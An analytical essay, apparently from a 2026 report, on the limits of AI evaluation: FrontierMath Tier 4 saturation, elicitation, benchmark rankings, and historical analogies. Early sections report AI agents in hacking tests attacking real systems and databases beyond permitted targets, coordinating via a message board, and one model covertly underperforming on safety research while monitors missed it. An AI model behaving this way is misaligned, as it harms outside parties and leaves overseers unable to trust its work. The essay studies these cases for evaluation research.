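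OpenAI traces the behaviour to training. The research model had sometimes earned rewards for getting round broken tasks, and its probing of forbidden infrastructure increased during at least one training run. OpenAI also found that the tendency to compromise infrastructure can fall more than a hundredfold under ordinary ChatGPT settings and instructions. This suggests that the test's unusual conditions mattered a great deal, although the figure is a best case from an evaluation that OpenAI wrote after the event. Evaluators face an awkward choice, because they remove safeguards and allow long runs to bring out the best performance, and those same conditions may make attacks more likely. In this case, agents were more likely to join the message board the longer they could reason.

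The incident also shows that faulty items are a more serious problem in tests of agents than in exams. The wrong answer keys that Land and Bikel found distort a score, but a capable agent given an impossible task in ExploitGym had days to look for a way round it. The message board also undermined the scores. A benchmark result is supposed to describe one system working on separate tasks, and an agent with hundreds of helpers is not the system OpenAI meant to test.

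### Claude on the real internet

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of its own cybersecurity tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents, and Anthropic later found a fourth. All four happened in hacking exercises from one outside supplier. The evaluators told the models that they were attacking fictional companies without internet access, but a configuration error had left the internet open. None of the instructions listed the systems the models were allowed to attack.

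In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library that most Python software comes from. Fifteen outside systems, probably scanners run by security companies, installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a company's live database. The model described its surroundings as a simulation throughout. Anthropic at first accepted that the model believed this and called the incidents closer to operational failures. Anthropic withdrew that judgement in September in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, and said it should not have based such strong claims about a model's beliefs on the model's own statements.

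To see whether the evidence had been clear enough, the researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each piece of output from the run separately. The copies judged 79% of the pieces to be signs of a real system. During the run, the model had clearly said that the system was real in about 1% of its steps. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because the researchers asked the copies directly, while the original model had to raise the question itself.

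Pausing the run at many points and asking the model the same question each time gives a better comparison. Soon after the model settled on its plan, it acknowledged a possible effect on the real world in about 88% of its answers. By the 250th step, that figure had dropped to about 15%, although the evidence that the internet was real had kept growing.

In other experiments, the researchers added signs that the internet was real when the model was about to commit to the upload. The model then said that the target might be real in 88% of re-runs, up from about 11%, but it still went beyond the exercise in about 45% of re-runs, with or without the added signs. Only a flat statement that the host was on the public internet stopped the upload by the original route, and even then the model looked for a simulated way to do it in 22% of re-runs. A reminder of the permitted targets stopped the model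 in 90% of re-runs if it came immediately before the next step, and in 40% if it came three steps earlier.

The other models behaved differently from Mythos 5. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it had found a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise, because its name was almost the same as the fictional target's. In re-runs, the model engaged with the company's site about 69% of the time. A record showing that the business was years old made no difference, but a notice forbidding access cut the figure to about 23%, and an explicit ban from the operator cut it to zero. An early version of Opus 4.6 broke its own target by accident and tried eight times to abandon the task, but the command for giving up did not work.

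An internal research model stopped as soon as it realised that its target was real. When Anthropic re-ran the model from the same point, it backed off only about 5% of the time. A single run shows only one of the many ways an AI system might act, and the good outcome here was mostly luck.

Anthropic's usual pre-release tests had not revealed any of this. The company had never run a hacking exercise that gave mixed signs of whether it was real and set a task with no permitted solution. It has since built one, in which Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of its runs, Mythos 5.1 in 33% and Opus 5 in 31%. In every run where a model did so, it had correctly said that at least part of the situation was fake, so the results don't show how often the models would do the same to a real company.

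At least one model that attacked outsiders in a test had not been misinformed. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate case in which the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access and the model then took unauthorised actions online.

### Evaluation awareness

In the Claude incidents, a model mistook real systems for a test. Most research on evaluation awareness concerns the opposite case, in which a model correctly recognises a test and behaves better. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) asked models which of 1,000 prompts and transcripts, drawn from 61 datasets, came from tests and which came from real use. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached an AUC of 0.83 and people reached 0.92, where 0.5 is guessing. These 2025 models had been asked to look for tests, so the result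 shows an ability but is little evidence of how often a model considers the question unprompted.

System cards usually count how often a model mentions that it might be in a test. Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) reported such remarks in about 13% of transcripts from its automated auditor. These counts miss any suspicion the model doesn't write down, so Anthropic also suppressed patterns inside the model associated with such suspicions. In some cases, the model's behaviour became worse.

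OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research had the same difficulty when they trained two models not to break rules covertly. Futurism's *Coming Out of Alignment* reports that covert actions fell about thirtyfold, but that the models often realised they were in an alignment test. In the underlying paper, Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) found that this awareness reduced covert behaviour, so part of the improvement might disappear in ordinary use.

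A test can make a model look better or worse than it is, depending on what the model does when it suspects it is being tested. The table shows two imaginary models that each recognise 90% of tests and mistake 5% of real situations for tests.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions when it assumes a test | 1% | 30% |
| Harmful actions when it assumes reality | 10% | 1% |
| Rate in the evaluation | 1.9% | 27.1% |
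| Rate in real use | 9.6% | 2.5% |

The evaluation understates model A's danger fivefold and overstates model B's elevenfold. Model A resembles the models that OpenAI and Apollo studied, and model B resembles the newer Claude models in Anthropic's exercise. Model B is still a concern because about 60% of the harm it does in real use comes from the few situations it mistakes for tests. An evaluator who knows only the evaluation rate cannot tell whether the model is like A or B, and so cannot correct for the error.

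### Worse work on safety research

A model's performance may also depend on the purpose of the task. OpenAI staff noticed that GPT-6 Astra sometimes abandoned working solutions or invented obstacles when helping with safety research. OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) tested this impression with matched coding tasks described either as safety research or as capabilities research, which aims to make models more capable. Astra completed about 10% of the graded items when they were described as safety research and about 16% when they were described as capabilities research. It did not say that it was holding back, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the underperformance.

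Matching the tasks was a good idea, because a low score alone doesn't show whether a model cannot do the work or will not. GPT-5.6 Sol showed practically no gap, which makes it less likely that the safety versions were harder. But the comparison gives only a difference between averages. Astra failed most of the items under both descriptions, so nobody can tell whether a particular failure was deliberate. An evaluator also needs about 490 independent items under each description to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between scores of 10% and 16% at the usual level of significance.

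The gap was associated with ethical doubts in the model's reasoning, and many of the tasks gave reason for such doubts. Some tasks involved teaching models to evade monitors, and OpenAI accepts that an open refusal would arguably have been right. The result may therefore not apply to safety work that nobody would object to. The gap grew during reinforcement learning, but OpenAI did not find the exact cause. The November result matters more for evaluators than the underperformance that researchers had earlier provoked in Astra, because it arose in ordinary work.

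### Participants who guess the purpose

Since at least 1962, psychologists have dealt with subjects who recognise a test. That year Martin Orne described "demand characteristics", the cues that tell participants what an experimenter expects. Orne and Scheibe (1964) showed how strong these cues can be by having 20 students sit alone in an ordinary room for four hours. Ten of them first gave a medical history and saw a tray of emergency drugs and a panic button. The other ten were told they were only a comparison group. The first ten showed more of the symptoms then associated with sensory deprivation, although neither group was deprived of anything.

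Orne's simplest remedy was to ask participants afterwards what they thought the study was about. He warned that people may hide what they have guessed, since neither they nor the experimenter wants to spoil the data. Evaluators can ask AI models too, but the answers are similarly unreliable. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13% of its answers to a normal question and in 27% when the researchers presented the question as a private note that operators would not read.

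As another remedy, Orne told some participants in studies of hypnosis to fake being hypnotised, without letting the hypnotist know which ones. If the fakers did everything the hypnotised participants did, the behaviour did not prove hypnosis. AI evaluators can similarly tell one copy of a model that the situation is a test and check whether it behaves like the copies that were told nothing.

Anthropic could return Mythos 5 to a particular step and change one line, which psychologists cannot do with a human participant. But the earlier steps remain in the model's context, and Mythos 5 tended to continue what it was already doing. A re-run from the middle may therefore reveal more about that tendency than about how the model would act from the start.

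### Patients who feign impairment

People who claim compensation for a head injury have a reason to do badly on memory tests, and neuropsychologists have developed tests to catch those who do so on purpose. In the Test of Memory Malingering, which Tombaugh published in 1996, an examiner shows a person 50 drawings of everyday objects, then pairs each drawing with a new one and asks which the person has seen before. The test looks difficult, but most patients with real brain injuries get at least 45 right on the second attempt. A lower score raises suspicion, except in people with dementia or some other severe conditions.

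A very low score is stronger evidence. Someone who remembers nothing and guesses will get about 25 right, and 18 or fewer only about 3% of the time. A person who gets 10 right almost certainly recognises the drawings and is choosing the wrong ones.

Detection relies on a known chance level and a large group of patients who really are impaired. A multiple-choice benchmark has a chance level, so evaluators can catch a model that scores too far below it. A model that aims for a believable 60% would escape detection, as would a careful patient. Hacking and coding tasks have no chance level, because a model that guesses at an exploit gets nothing. Astra's 10% on safety work was far above what guessing would achieve, and it looked suspicious only when compared with the matched tasks.

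The group of impaired patients is harder to replace. Doctors know how people with brain injuries perform because they have tested many whose injuries show up on scans. No scan shows that a model truly lacks an ability. Evaluators can use older models as a rough substitute and investigate further when a new model fails a task its predecessor solved. They can also train a model to hide an ability and see whether their methods expose it, much as Kaur recommends for red teams. They first have to rule out poor prompting, which can produce the same low score as deliberate failure.

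### Volkswagen's emissions software

Volkswagen's diesel cars contained software that recognised an official emissions test. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's notice of violation in September 2015, the software used the car's speed, how long the engine had been running, the air pressure and the position of the steering wheel, which nobody moves in a laboratory test even though the car's wheels are turning. When these signs indicated a test, the software turned on the full emissions controls. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

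The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, paid for the tests that exposed this. It had expected diesels sold in the US to do well. Engineers at West Virginia University put portable measuring equipment in three cars and drove them on ordinary roads. In results published in 2014, a Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the US limit and a Passat 5 to 20 times, while a BMW mostly stayed within it. California's regulator then repeated the tests, and Volkswagen admitted the deception after regulators refused to approve its models for the following year.

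The engineers succeeded because they could measure the same gas in the laboratory and on the road, where nothing indicated to the software that it was being tested. AI developers can likewise compare test results with records of real use, and they have millions of conversations where the engineers had three cars. But no sensor measures harm directly, and developers rely on AI graders that a model's own account can mislead. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged about 1% of the actions in the Mythos 5 run when it read the model's reasoning as well, and about 50% when it did not.

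Models in real use also have few opportunities for the rarest and most serious behaviour. A car produces exhaust on every trip, but hardly any customer gives a model an impossible hacking task and an open internet connection. The misconfigured exercises did this by accident, so they tested models under real conditions. Repeating them on purpose would put other people's systems at risk.

Once investigators suspected Volkswagen, they could also look in the code for the instructions that changed the car's behavior during a test. A model's weights contain no readable instruction of this kind, and probably nobody at the company intended the model to behave differently in a test. Anthropic looked inside Mythos 5 for signs that the model's statements differed from its internal state. It found some, which it describes as weak evidence.

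### The sceptical reading

Some people see the incidents as ordinary security failures. McKerchar, in *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, a commentary from the security company Sophos, calls the OpenAI case more a story of failed containment than of an attacker, and says that the security fundamentals of the last three decades still decide the outcome. Much of OpenAI's own account supports this view. Its agents shared credentials they should not have, and staff let a run continue after an alarm. Anthropic likewise believes that its incidents would not have happened if the environments had been cut off from the internet as planned. Better isolation would have protected Hugging Face whatever the agents were trying to do, but OpenAI would not have learned from it what its models do when a task is impossible, which customers who use them outside a sandbox need to know.

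Summerfield and colleagues (2025) raise a different objection in *Lessons from a Chimp*, published a year before the incidents. They compare research on AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of goals that developers did not intend, with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. Researchers then reported that chimpanzees combined signs creatively. Herbert Terrace, who had raised a chimpanzee called Nim, later studied the films and concluded that Nim was mostly copying his teachers or signing to get a reward. Summerfield and colleagues find that much of the research on scheming likewise attributes human traits too readily, relies on anecdotes, and lacks a clear theory of what would count as evidence.

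The objection applies most directly to the parts of the Hugging Face investigation that make the agents sound like conspirators. Agents wrote of honouring commitments and of sacrificing themselves for the collective. These phrases are weak evidence of anything like loyalty, because the models learned from human writing and OpenAI had trained them to cooperate with other agents. The investigators also picked their examples from an enormous amount of text with the help of an AI system that had its own biases. Anthropic's term "biased reasoning" carries some of the same risk of misleading readers, because it suggests a mind that half knows the truth.

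The objection has less force against the experiments with a comparison group. Mythos 5 carried on in about 45% of re-runs whether or not the researchers strengthened the evidence, a result that does not depend on what the model believed. Anthropic also gave a simplified copy of the Hugging Face scenario to eight of its production models, and none attacked. A version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had trained to exploit flaws in its tasks attacked in 38% of runs, which points to training as a cause without assuming a hidden motive. The objection applies to only part of OpenAI's study of Astra. Evaluators have to allow for the measured gap between 10% and 16% whatever its cause, but the explanation that the model held back because of ethical doubts rests on the model's own words.

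## FrontierMath Tier 4, a test exhausted in fourteen months

A test can stop being useful even if every model tries to solve it as intended. In July 2025 Epoch AI introduced a test of 50 mathematics problems and made only two of them public. It warned that AI might not solve some of the problems for decades. By September 2026 AI models had solved every problem still in the set.

### How Epoch AI built the problems

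Epoch started the FrontierMath benchmark in November 2024, when older tests such as GSM8K no longer separated the best models. It had mathematicians write 300 unpublished problems in three tiers, from hard olympiad questions to exploratory research at the level of a beginning doctoral student. Leading models solved fewer than 2%. According to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology site 量子位 (QbitAI), the mathematician Terence Tao thought the hardest tier might stump AI for several years. Models that reason at length caught up sooner, and Epoch added a fourth tier on July 11, 2025.

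Most of the Tier 4 problem writers were professors and postdoctoral researchers. Each did a few weeks of research in their own field and condensed the result into one question whose answer a computer could check. Epoch AI brought several dozen mathematicians together for a two-day retreat to finish the set. Participants told Research in Poland (2025) that no mathematician could solve all 50 problems. Each problem's writer, however, believed they knew its answer.

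A model submits its answer as a short Python program, which often just returns a whole number. It may reason and run code first, using up to a million tokens (words or word fragments). There is no partial credit and nobody grades the argument, which makes marking easy but lets a model get the point without a proof. At launch, models had solved three of the problems across all attempts combined, and those solutions relied on correct but poorly justified assumptions.

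### From 6% to 98%

量子位 puts the best score at launch at about 5%. Wolf (2025), in *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics*, gives 6.3% for OpenAI's o4-mini, which solved three of the 48 problems that Epoch kept private. Most leading models scored zero. The table shows some of the later scores.

| Model | Score on Tier 4 | Version of the test |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 6.3% | original |
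| GPT-5 Pro | 13% | original |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 19% | original |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 38% | original |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.0% | revised |
| Claude Fable 5 | 90.2% | revised |
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% | revised |

Astra's score corresponds to 40 correct answers on the revised test's 41 private problems. In its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI rounds the score to 98% and says that the model saturates the test. Epoch also declared the tier saturated, but because at least one model had now solved each problem in at least one attempt. Astra had just solved the last one. Jay Pantone of Marquette University, who wrote that problem, said that earlier models had looked for numerical shortcuts, while Astra's solution was close to his own.

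The test changed along the way, which complicates the comparison. In November 2025 Epoch gave models ten times as many tokens because they were increasingly running out. The answer key was also unreliable. OpenAI found more errors than it had expected, and Epoch began an audit in which GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 looked for suspicious problems and mathematicians then checked them. In May 2026 Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that the audit had flagged fatal errors in about a third of all problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that the June revision addressed errors in 42% of the full benchmark. In Tier 4, Epoch corrected 12 problems and removed 7, leaving 43.

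So 19 of the original 50 problems were defective. GPT-5.4 Pro's 38% was 18 right answers. If no model could score on a defective problem, those 18 came from at most 31 sound ones, and a fairer score would be at least 58%. That assumption is extreme, because some errors may not have changed the answer, but part of the jump from 38% to 83% probably came from repairing the test. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records an earlier correction to a public sample problem from the lower tiers. Several models had correctly answered the question as printed, but its author had meant to ask a different one.

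OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the 48 private problems, with solutions. If its models had learned those answers, they should do better on those problems than on the 20 that Epoch AI kept to itself. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro instead solved 25% of the problems OpenAI could see and 55% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Fortune (2026) found that OpenAI had briefly changed the Tier 4 scores of GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5.1, but not Astra's, in its announcement of Astra, which made Astra's lead look larger.

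### How long other tests last

Exam boards use each school exam paper for only one sitting. Pupils then use it for practice, and the board writes new questions on the same syllabus. The format can last for decades because each year's new pupils know about as much as the previous year's.

Intelligence tests last longer because psychologists keep the questions confidential. The Wechsler test for adults, one of the most widely used, came out in 1955, and new editions followed in 1981, 1997, 2008 and 2024. One reason for new editions is that scores in many countries rose by about three IQ points a decade in the 20th century, so later test takers scored too high against old norms. At that rate, a population takes 50 years to gain 15 points, which is one standard deviation.

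Pupils start afresh each year, but developers build each generation of language models on what they learned from the last. They also know which benchmarks customers look at. The examination board's remedy of writing new questions of the same difficulty helps against leaks, but it would not have kept Tier 4 useful, because a model that solves 40 problems out of 41 would solve most of the replacements too. Epoch would have needed harder problems, which take a long time to write. If each author spent three weeks on a problem, the original 50 took 150 weeks, almost three years of full-time work for one mathematician.

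The test was useful for less than fourteen months. At the start, most of the leading models scored zero, so it could not separate them. At the end, Fable 5 and Astra were three problems apart, a difference that could easily be luck.

### The same models at work

Companies mostly want to know whether a model can do useful work, so Epoch also tested models on the work of its own staff. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) describes tasks such as designing a graphic and planning a research project, which require a model to gather context and use tools. The test covered 11 tasks and six models (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Epoch scored the results against the list of requirements it would apply to an employee's work, and a score of 100% meant it could hand the task over to the model.

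Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with 65% each. Hong and colleagues stress that this is still failure, because Epoch would have rejected or sent back all of this work if a person had submitted it. When asked for a graphic in Epoch's style, Fable 5.1 put too much information in its chart, although it had many examples to follow, while an Epoch designer made a simple one.

Partial success may have so little economic effect because a model that meets most requirements can still fail most tasks. Suppose a task has ten requirements and a model meets each one independently 90% of the time. It meets all ten only 35% of the time, so somebody has to check and repair most of its work. If the model improves to 97% on each requirement, the share of flawless work rises to 74%. So a small gain near the top of the scale can matter more than a large one in the middle.

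In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported results for newer models, including the two at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number. People graded the work. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points less than Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on the index. None of the six models met the employee standard on any task, but two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by humans, so they would make poor graders of such tasks.

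Two models can score about the same on an index for different reasons. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, split the index by subject for the previous versions. Astra scored 166 overall and Fable 5.1 scored 164, but Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164 in software engineering, while Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics. The better choice of model therefore depends on the task. Benchmarks also favour tasks whose answers are easy to grade, and Hong and colleagues found that models did better on clearly defined tasks than on those that call for judgement.

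The 17-point gap is uncertain. With 11 tasks, as in October, a single task going from complete failure to complete success moves the average by nine points, and all the tasks come from one research organisation. Epoch also drops tasks that models have mastered. It removed a basic chart task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. This selection partly explains why no model met the standard on any task.

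Results on paid freelance projects suggest a similar gap between benchmark scores and performance at work. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* covers projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Human evaluators compared each model's work with what a paid professional had delivered. Claude Fable 5, which solved 90% of Tier 4, did at least as well as the professional on 15.8% of the projects. This is the best result so far, whereas the best when the index started was 2.5%. Benchmark scores and useful work have risen together, so a higher score is some evidence of a more useful model, but a manager cannot use it to decide which tasks to hand over.

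### What a failed test proves

When a model fails, the evaluators may simply not have got the best out of it. Let s(e) be the model's expected score with set-up e, which covers the prompt, the tools and the computing time. The model's capability C is the highest score that any set-up would produce:

C = max s(e), over all possible set-ups e

Evaluators can try only a few set-ups, and for each of them s(e) ≤ C. Apart from luck, a test therefore gives a lower bound on capability. A better set-up can only raise that bound, and no number of failures gives an upper bound.

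Some failures have nothing to do with ability. When Epoch tested Grok 4 in July 2025, the model scored 2%, but on 8 of the 48 problems the connection to its developer's servers failed or timed out, and Epoch generally counted these as wrong answers. Chance also affects which problems a model solves. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro solved six problems in each of two runs, but eight different problems across both. Models also mistake technical failures for a lack of ability when they act as evaluators. In Epoch's work tasks, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models with such a low token limit that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented this as a key finding about what the models could do.

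First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI on research mathematics, recently measured how much elicitation can change a result. In October it gave five systems ten problems with known solutions of at most 12 pages. Each system had 24 hours and no human help. Thirty experts then met for two days to grade the proofs without knowing which system had written them. Systems lost points for wrong answers, so a wrong answer scored worse than no answer.

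GPT-6 Astra solved seven of the ten problems on its own, at a cost of $36. ProofCouncil, a harness that also runs on Astra, solved nine for $1,888. A harness is a program that breaks a problem into steps, calls a model many times and checks the work. An evaluator who tested only the plain model would have underestimated Astra's ability by two problems, but using the harness cost 52 times as much. Ten problems are too few for a precise estimate, though the harness also led by two in the previous round.

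Other comparisons show larger effects. The reference site AgentWiki reports that Google's "AI co-mathematician", which coordinates several steps of a research project, scored 48% on Tier 4, while Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 19% by itself. Fortune found that OpenAI had listed two scores for GPT-5.6 Sol on the hacking benchmark ExploitBench, 5.5% and 11.5%. OpenAI said the higher one came from a level of reasoning that customers cannot buy. That makes the lower score more useful to customers, though the higher one better indicates what OpenAI itself could do with the model.

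Spending more does not always help. First Proof also tested a system based on Kimi K3, a model that anyone can download. The system cost about $2,000, and every solution it submitted had major errors. If evaluators spend fifty times as much and the score barely changes, they have some reason to think they are near the limit of current methods. They still cannot rule out that a better method would raise the score, or that the model is holding back on purpose, as Astra did in some safety research.

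### When nobody has the answers

A success proves an ability only if somebody can recognise it. Medical evaluators use a reference standard, such as the specialists' grades of the retinal photographs for LumineticsCore. A new ability may have no such standard, and the model may be better at the task than the people who would have to supply one.

Near the top of the scale, errors in the answer key can reverse a ranking. If the key is wrong on 10% of the items, a model that answers every item correctly scores 90%, and a worse model that gives some of the same wrong answers as the key could score higher.

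Other models can help to find the errors, as they did in Epoch's audit, but they cannot replace experts. In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (2024), Florian Dorner, Vivian Nastl and Moritz Hardt studied using a strong model to judge many answers and a smaller number of expert judgements to correct for its biases. They proved that this can at best halve the number of expert judgements needed if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates. Evaluators face this limit whenever the newest model, the one they are testing, is also the best judge available.

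One solution is to choose tasks that are hard to solve but easy to check. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* describes a collection of unsolved problems that mathematicians care about. The contributors guessed how long the best-placed mathematician would have to work full-time for an even chance of solving them, and their guesses ranged from about a week to ten years. There is no answer key, so a computer program checks whether a proposed solution has the required properties. According to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026), a success enters the headline count only after a mathematician confirms it.

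*FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, goes further and requires full proofs. It uses 68 open problems from the 652 on a website about the questions of the mathematician Paul Erdős. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. With a budget of $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra solved two, or 3%, and four other systems solved none. Astra scored 98% on Tier 4, which also tests research-level mathematics, but the people who wrote its problems had already solved them, whereas nobody had solved the Erdős problems. The 3% is a lower bound, since Astra was tested with one particular harness and might solve more with a different one or a larger budget.

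The design also responds to a complaint from Tao. When companies announce that AI has solved a famous problem, they rarely disclose how many others it failed to solve, what the attempts cost, how much human mathematicians helped, or how much of the solution was already in the literature. With a fixed list of problems, a fixed budget and no human help, readers know all of this except how much of a solution was already in the literature.

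Mathematics suits this approach unusually well, and so does software if the tests cover everything the program must do. No program can check whether a research plan is promising or legal advice is wise. Even in mathematics, a correct proof may be poor work. The experts at First Proof judged that only four of Astra's ten solutions cited earlier research adequately.

### Clever Hans and the gibbons

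Psychologists who study animals face both problems, because they cannot explain the task to the animal and have no independent record of what it can do. They therefore distinguish an animal's competence (what it can do) from its performance (what it shows in a particular test).

In Berlin in the early 1900s, a horse called Clever Hans answered arithmetic questions by tapping with a hoof. Its owner, a retired teacher, seems to have been sincere, and in 1904 a commission of experts found no trickery. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then varied the conditions. He found that Hans was rarely right when the questioner did not know the answer, or when blinkers kept the horse from seeing the questioner. Pfungst discovered that people unknowingly leaned forward slightly to watch the hoof and straightened up when the taps reached the right number, which was the horse's signal to stop. He found it hard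 to stop doing this himself.

This qualifies the rule that a success proves an ability. Hans was right again and again without being able to add. His success proved a different ability, reading tiny movements in people. Similarly, a right answer on Tier 4 proves that a model can produce that answer, but not that it can do research mathematics, because it may have guessed a pattern from numerical examples. Pantone's comparison of Astra's solution with his own is therefore better evidence of that ability than another point on the score.

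Evaluators can copy Pfungst's method by removing the suspected cue and checking whether the model still performs as well. For example, they can change the numbers in a problem, or delete the question and leave only the answer options. If a model still picks the right option without the question, the test measures something other than the intended ability. The cue can also come from a person. A mathematician who guides a model through a long proof and says "try again" only after wrong steps is cueing the model, much as the people who leaned over Hans cued him.

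The opposite error is to underestimate an animal because the test does not suit its body. In early experiments, gibbons did worse than other apes at pulling in food with a string. In results published in 1967, Benjamin Beck pointed out that gibbons have trouble picking up a string from a flat surface because their fingers are long and hooked for swinging from branches. When he raised the strings off the ground, the gibbons succeeded, which showed that their hands had caused the earlier failures. Similarly, a model may fail a task because it cannot operate an unfamiliar program, and a harness removes that obstacle as raising the strings did for the gibbons.

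The analogy with animal research has limits. A gibbon's abilities stay much the same for the length of a study, so researchers can refine a test for years and later teams can repeat it, but a developer may withdraw a model before anyone has found the right way to test it. Unlike animals, language models have also learned from a great deal of text about benchmarks.

### Thermometers before a theory of temperature

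Comparative psychologists can at least describe the ability they are looking for, such as adding two numbers. Physicists had to build the thermometer before they knew what it measured. To use mercury as a thermometer, they had to know how its volume depends on temperature, but they needed a thermometer to find that out. In *Inventing Temperature* (2004), the philosopher and historian of science Hasok Chang explains how they escaped this apparent circle.

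Early thermometer makers built tubes of liquid that rose and fell roughly in line with how hot or cold things felt. The tubes proved more consistent than skin. Well water feels warm in winter and cool in summer, but the liquid in the tube barely moves, and people came to trust the tube. The makers then needed fixed points. Boiling water was an obvious choice, but its temperature varied with air pressure and even with the vessel. By trial and error, they found that the steam above the water was steadier.

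Scientists still had to choose which fluid to use. Thermometers filled with mercury, alcohol and air can agree at the freezing and boiling points of water and still disagree in between. In the 1840s the French physicist Victor Regnault found a way to choose without a theory. He assumed only that a body has one temperature at a time, so all thermometers of a good type must agree. Mercury thermometers failed this test at high temperatures because different kinds of glass gave different readings. Air thermometers passed, even when Regnault varied the density of the air. A satisfactory theoretical definition of temperature came later, from William Thomson (Lord Kelvin).

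AI evaluators could apply Regnault's test now. Two teams would use the same recipe to write benchmarks for the same construct, without seeing each other's questions, and then check whether the results agree. If they don't, the recipe is at fault, however the construct should be defined. FrontierMath has also gone through a cycle like the one Chang describes. Mathematicians wrote the problems, models that could solve many of them exposed errors, and the mathematicians used those findings to improve the test.

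Epoch anchors its index to the scores of two older models, which serve as fixed points much as the freezing and boiling points of water did for Celsius. Unlike water, an old model remains available only if its developer keeps it available. Other scores on the index can also shift. Lee gives Fable 5.1 a score of 164, but by October 23 Epoch had it at 166, according to Mantell and Stewart.

Physicists were also lucky, because temperature turned out to be a single quantity. Nobody knows whether "mathematical ability" in models is a single quantity too. Astra's scores of 98% and 3% don't settle it, because the two tests may measure the same ability at different levels of difficulty, or different abilities. Physicists also didn't have to deal with people trying to raise the thermometer's reading. A developer who trains a model on problems like those in a benchmark raises the score, perhaps without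 raising the ability by as much.

### What a ranking can still establish

Hardt, a computer scientist who published a book on benchmarks in 2026, starts from this last difficulty. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) reports that he considers benchmarks fundamentally broken but repairable, and calls them "the mistake that made machine learning". Benchmarks have had great influence, and a neural network's clear win on one of them, ImageNet, set off the current wave of AI research in 2012.

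Hardt's research suggests that such a flawed tool worked because the ranking of models often holds even when their scores change, as happened when researchers rebuilt the ImageNet test set. The ranking is enough for someone who wants to know which of two methods is better.

The ranking is less reliable for language models because developers train them on different data. One model may have seen thousands of exercises in the style of a particular benchmark and another hardly any. In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (2025), Hardt and his colleagues proposed giving every model the same extra training on relevant material before the test. When they tried this with 61 models on 24 benchmarks, the rankings from different benchmarks, which had often contradicted each other, agreed much better.

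This is also a form of elicitation, because the extra training brings out abilities that a model has but does not show when first given the task. But it measures a model's potential, and a customer who will use the model without further training may care more about the original ranking. It also requires training the model, which companies with closed models may not allow. The 61 models were also much smaller than today's best.

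A ranking also needs a test that still separates the models. Tier 4 no longer separates the top models, and the Epoch index ranks GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2 as near equals although their work for Epoch differed by 17 points. Even a perfect ranking would show only how models compare. It can help a hospital choose between two models for summarising records, but if both invent diagnoses, the hospital should use neither. OpenAI faced an absolute question when it had to decide whether Astra's hacking ability was critical, and knowing that Astra was better than Sol could not settle it.

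## Independent evaluators and what they are allowed to see

OpenAI itself judged GPT-6 Astra's hacking ability to be critical, using tests it had designed and records that few outsiders could read. When an aircraft maker or drug company makes a similar claim, a public authority checks it. Older fields' testing methods often suit AI poorly, but their institutions might be worth copying.

### Eight fields and two approaches

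In December 2024 Microsoft brought together experts on civil aviation, cybersecurity, financial services, genome editing, medical devices, nanoscience, nuclear energy and pharmaceuticals, who wrote case studies of testing in their fields. Aboy and Minssen wrote the one on medical devices. Microsoft wrote in its 2025 summary that the strict tests before use in aviation, medicine and nuclear power give strong assurance but cost a lot, adapt slowly and depend on decades of documented failures and technical standards. It added that in cybersecurity and banking, where the outcome depends on changing surroundings, testers mainly look for weaknesses to repair.

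The experts also warned that early choices are hard to reverse. The FDA, for example, still uses the 510(k) route fifteen years after the Institute of Medicine recommended replacing it.

Microsoft sees closer parallels to AI in genome editing and nanoscience, because the risks of a general-purpose technique are hard to judge until somebody applies it. For example, a single rule for titanium dioxide, a white powder that often contains nanoparticles, would not have suited both food and sunscreen. The European Union banned it as a food colouring in 2022 because its experts could not rule out damage to DNA, but still allows it in sunscreen.

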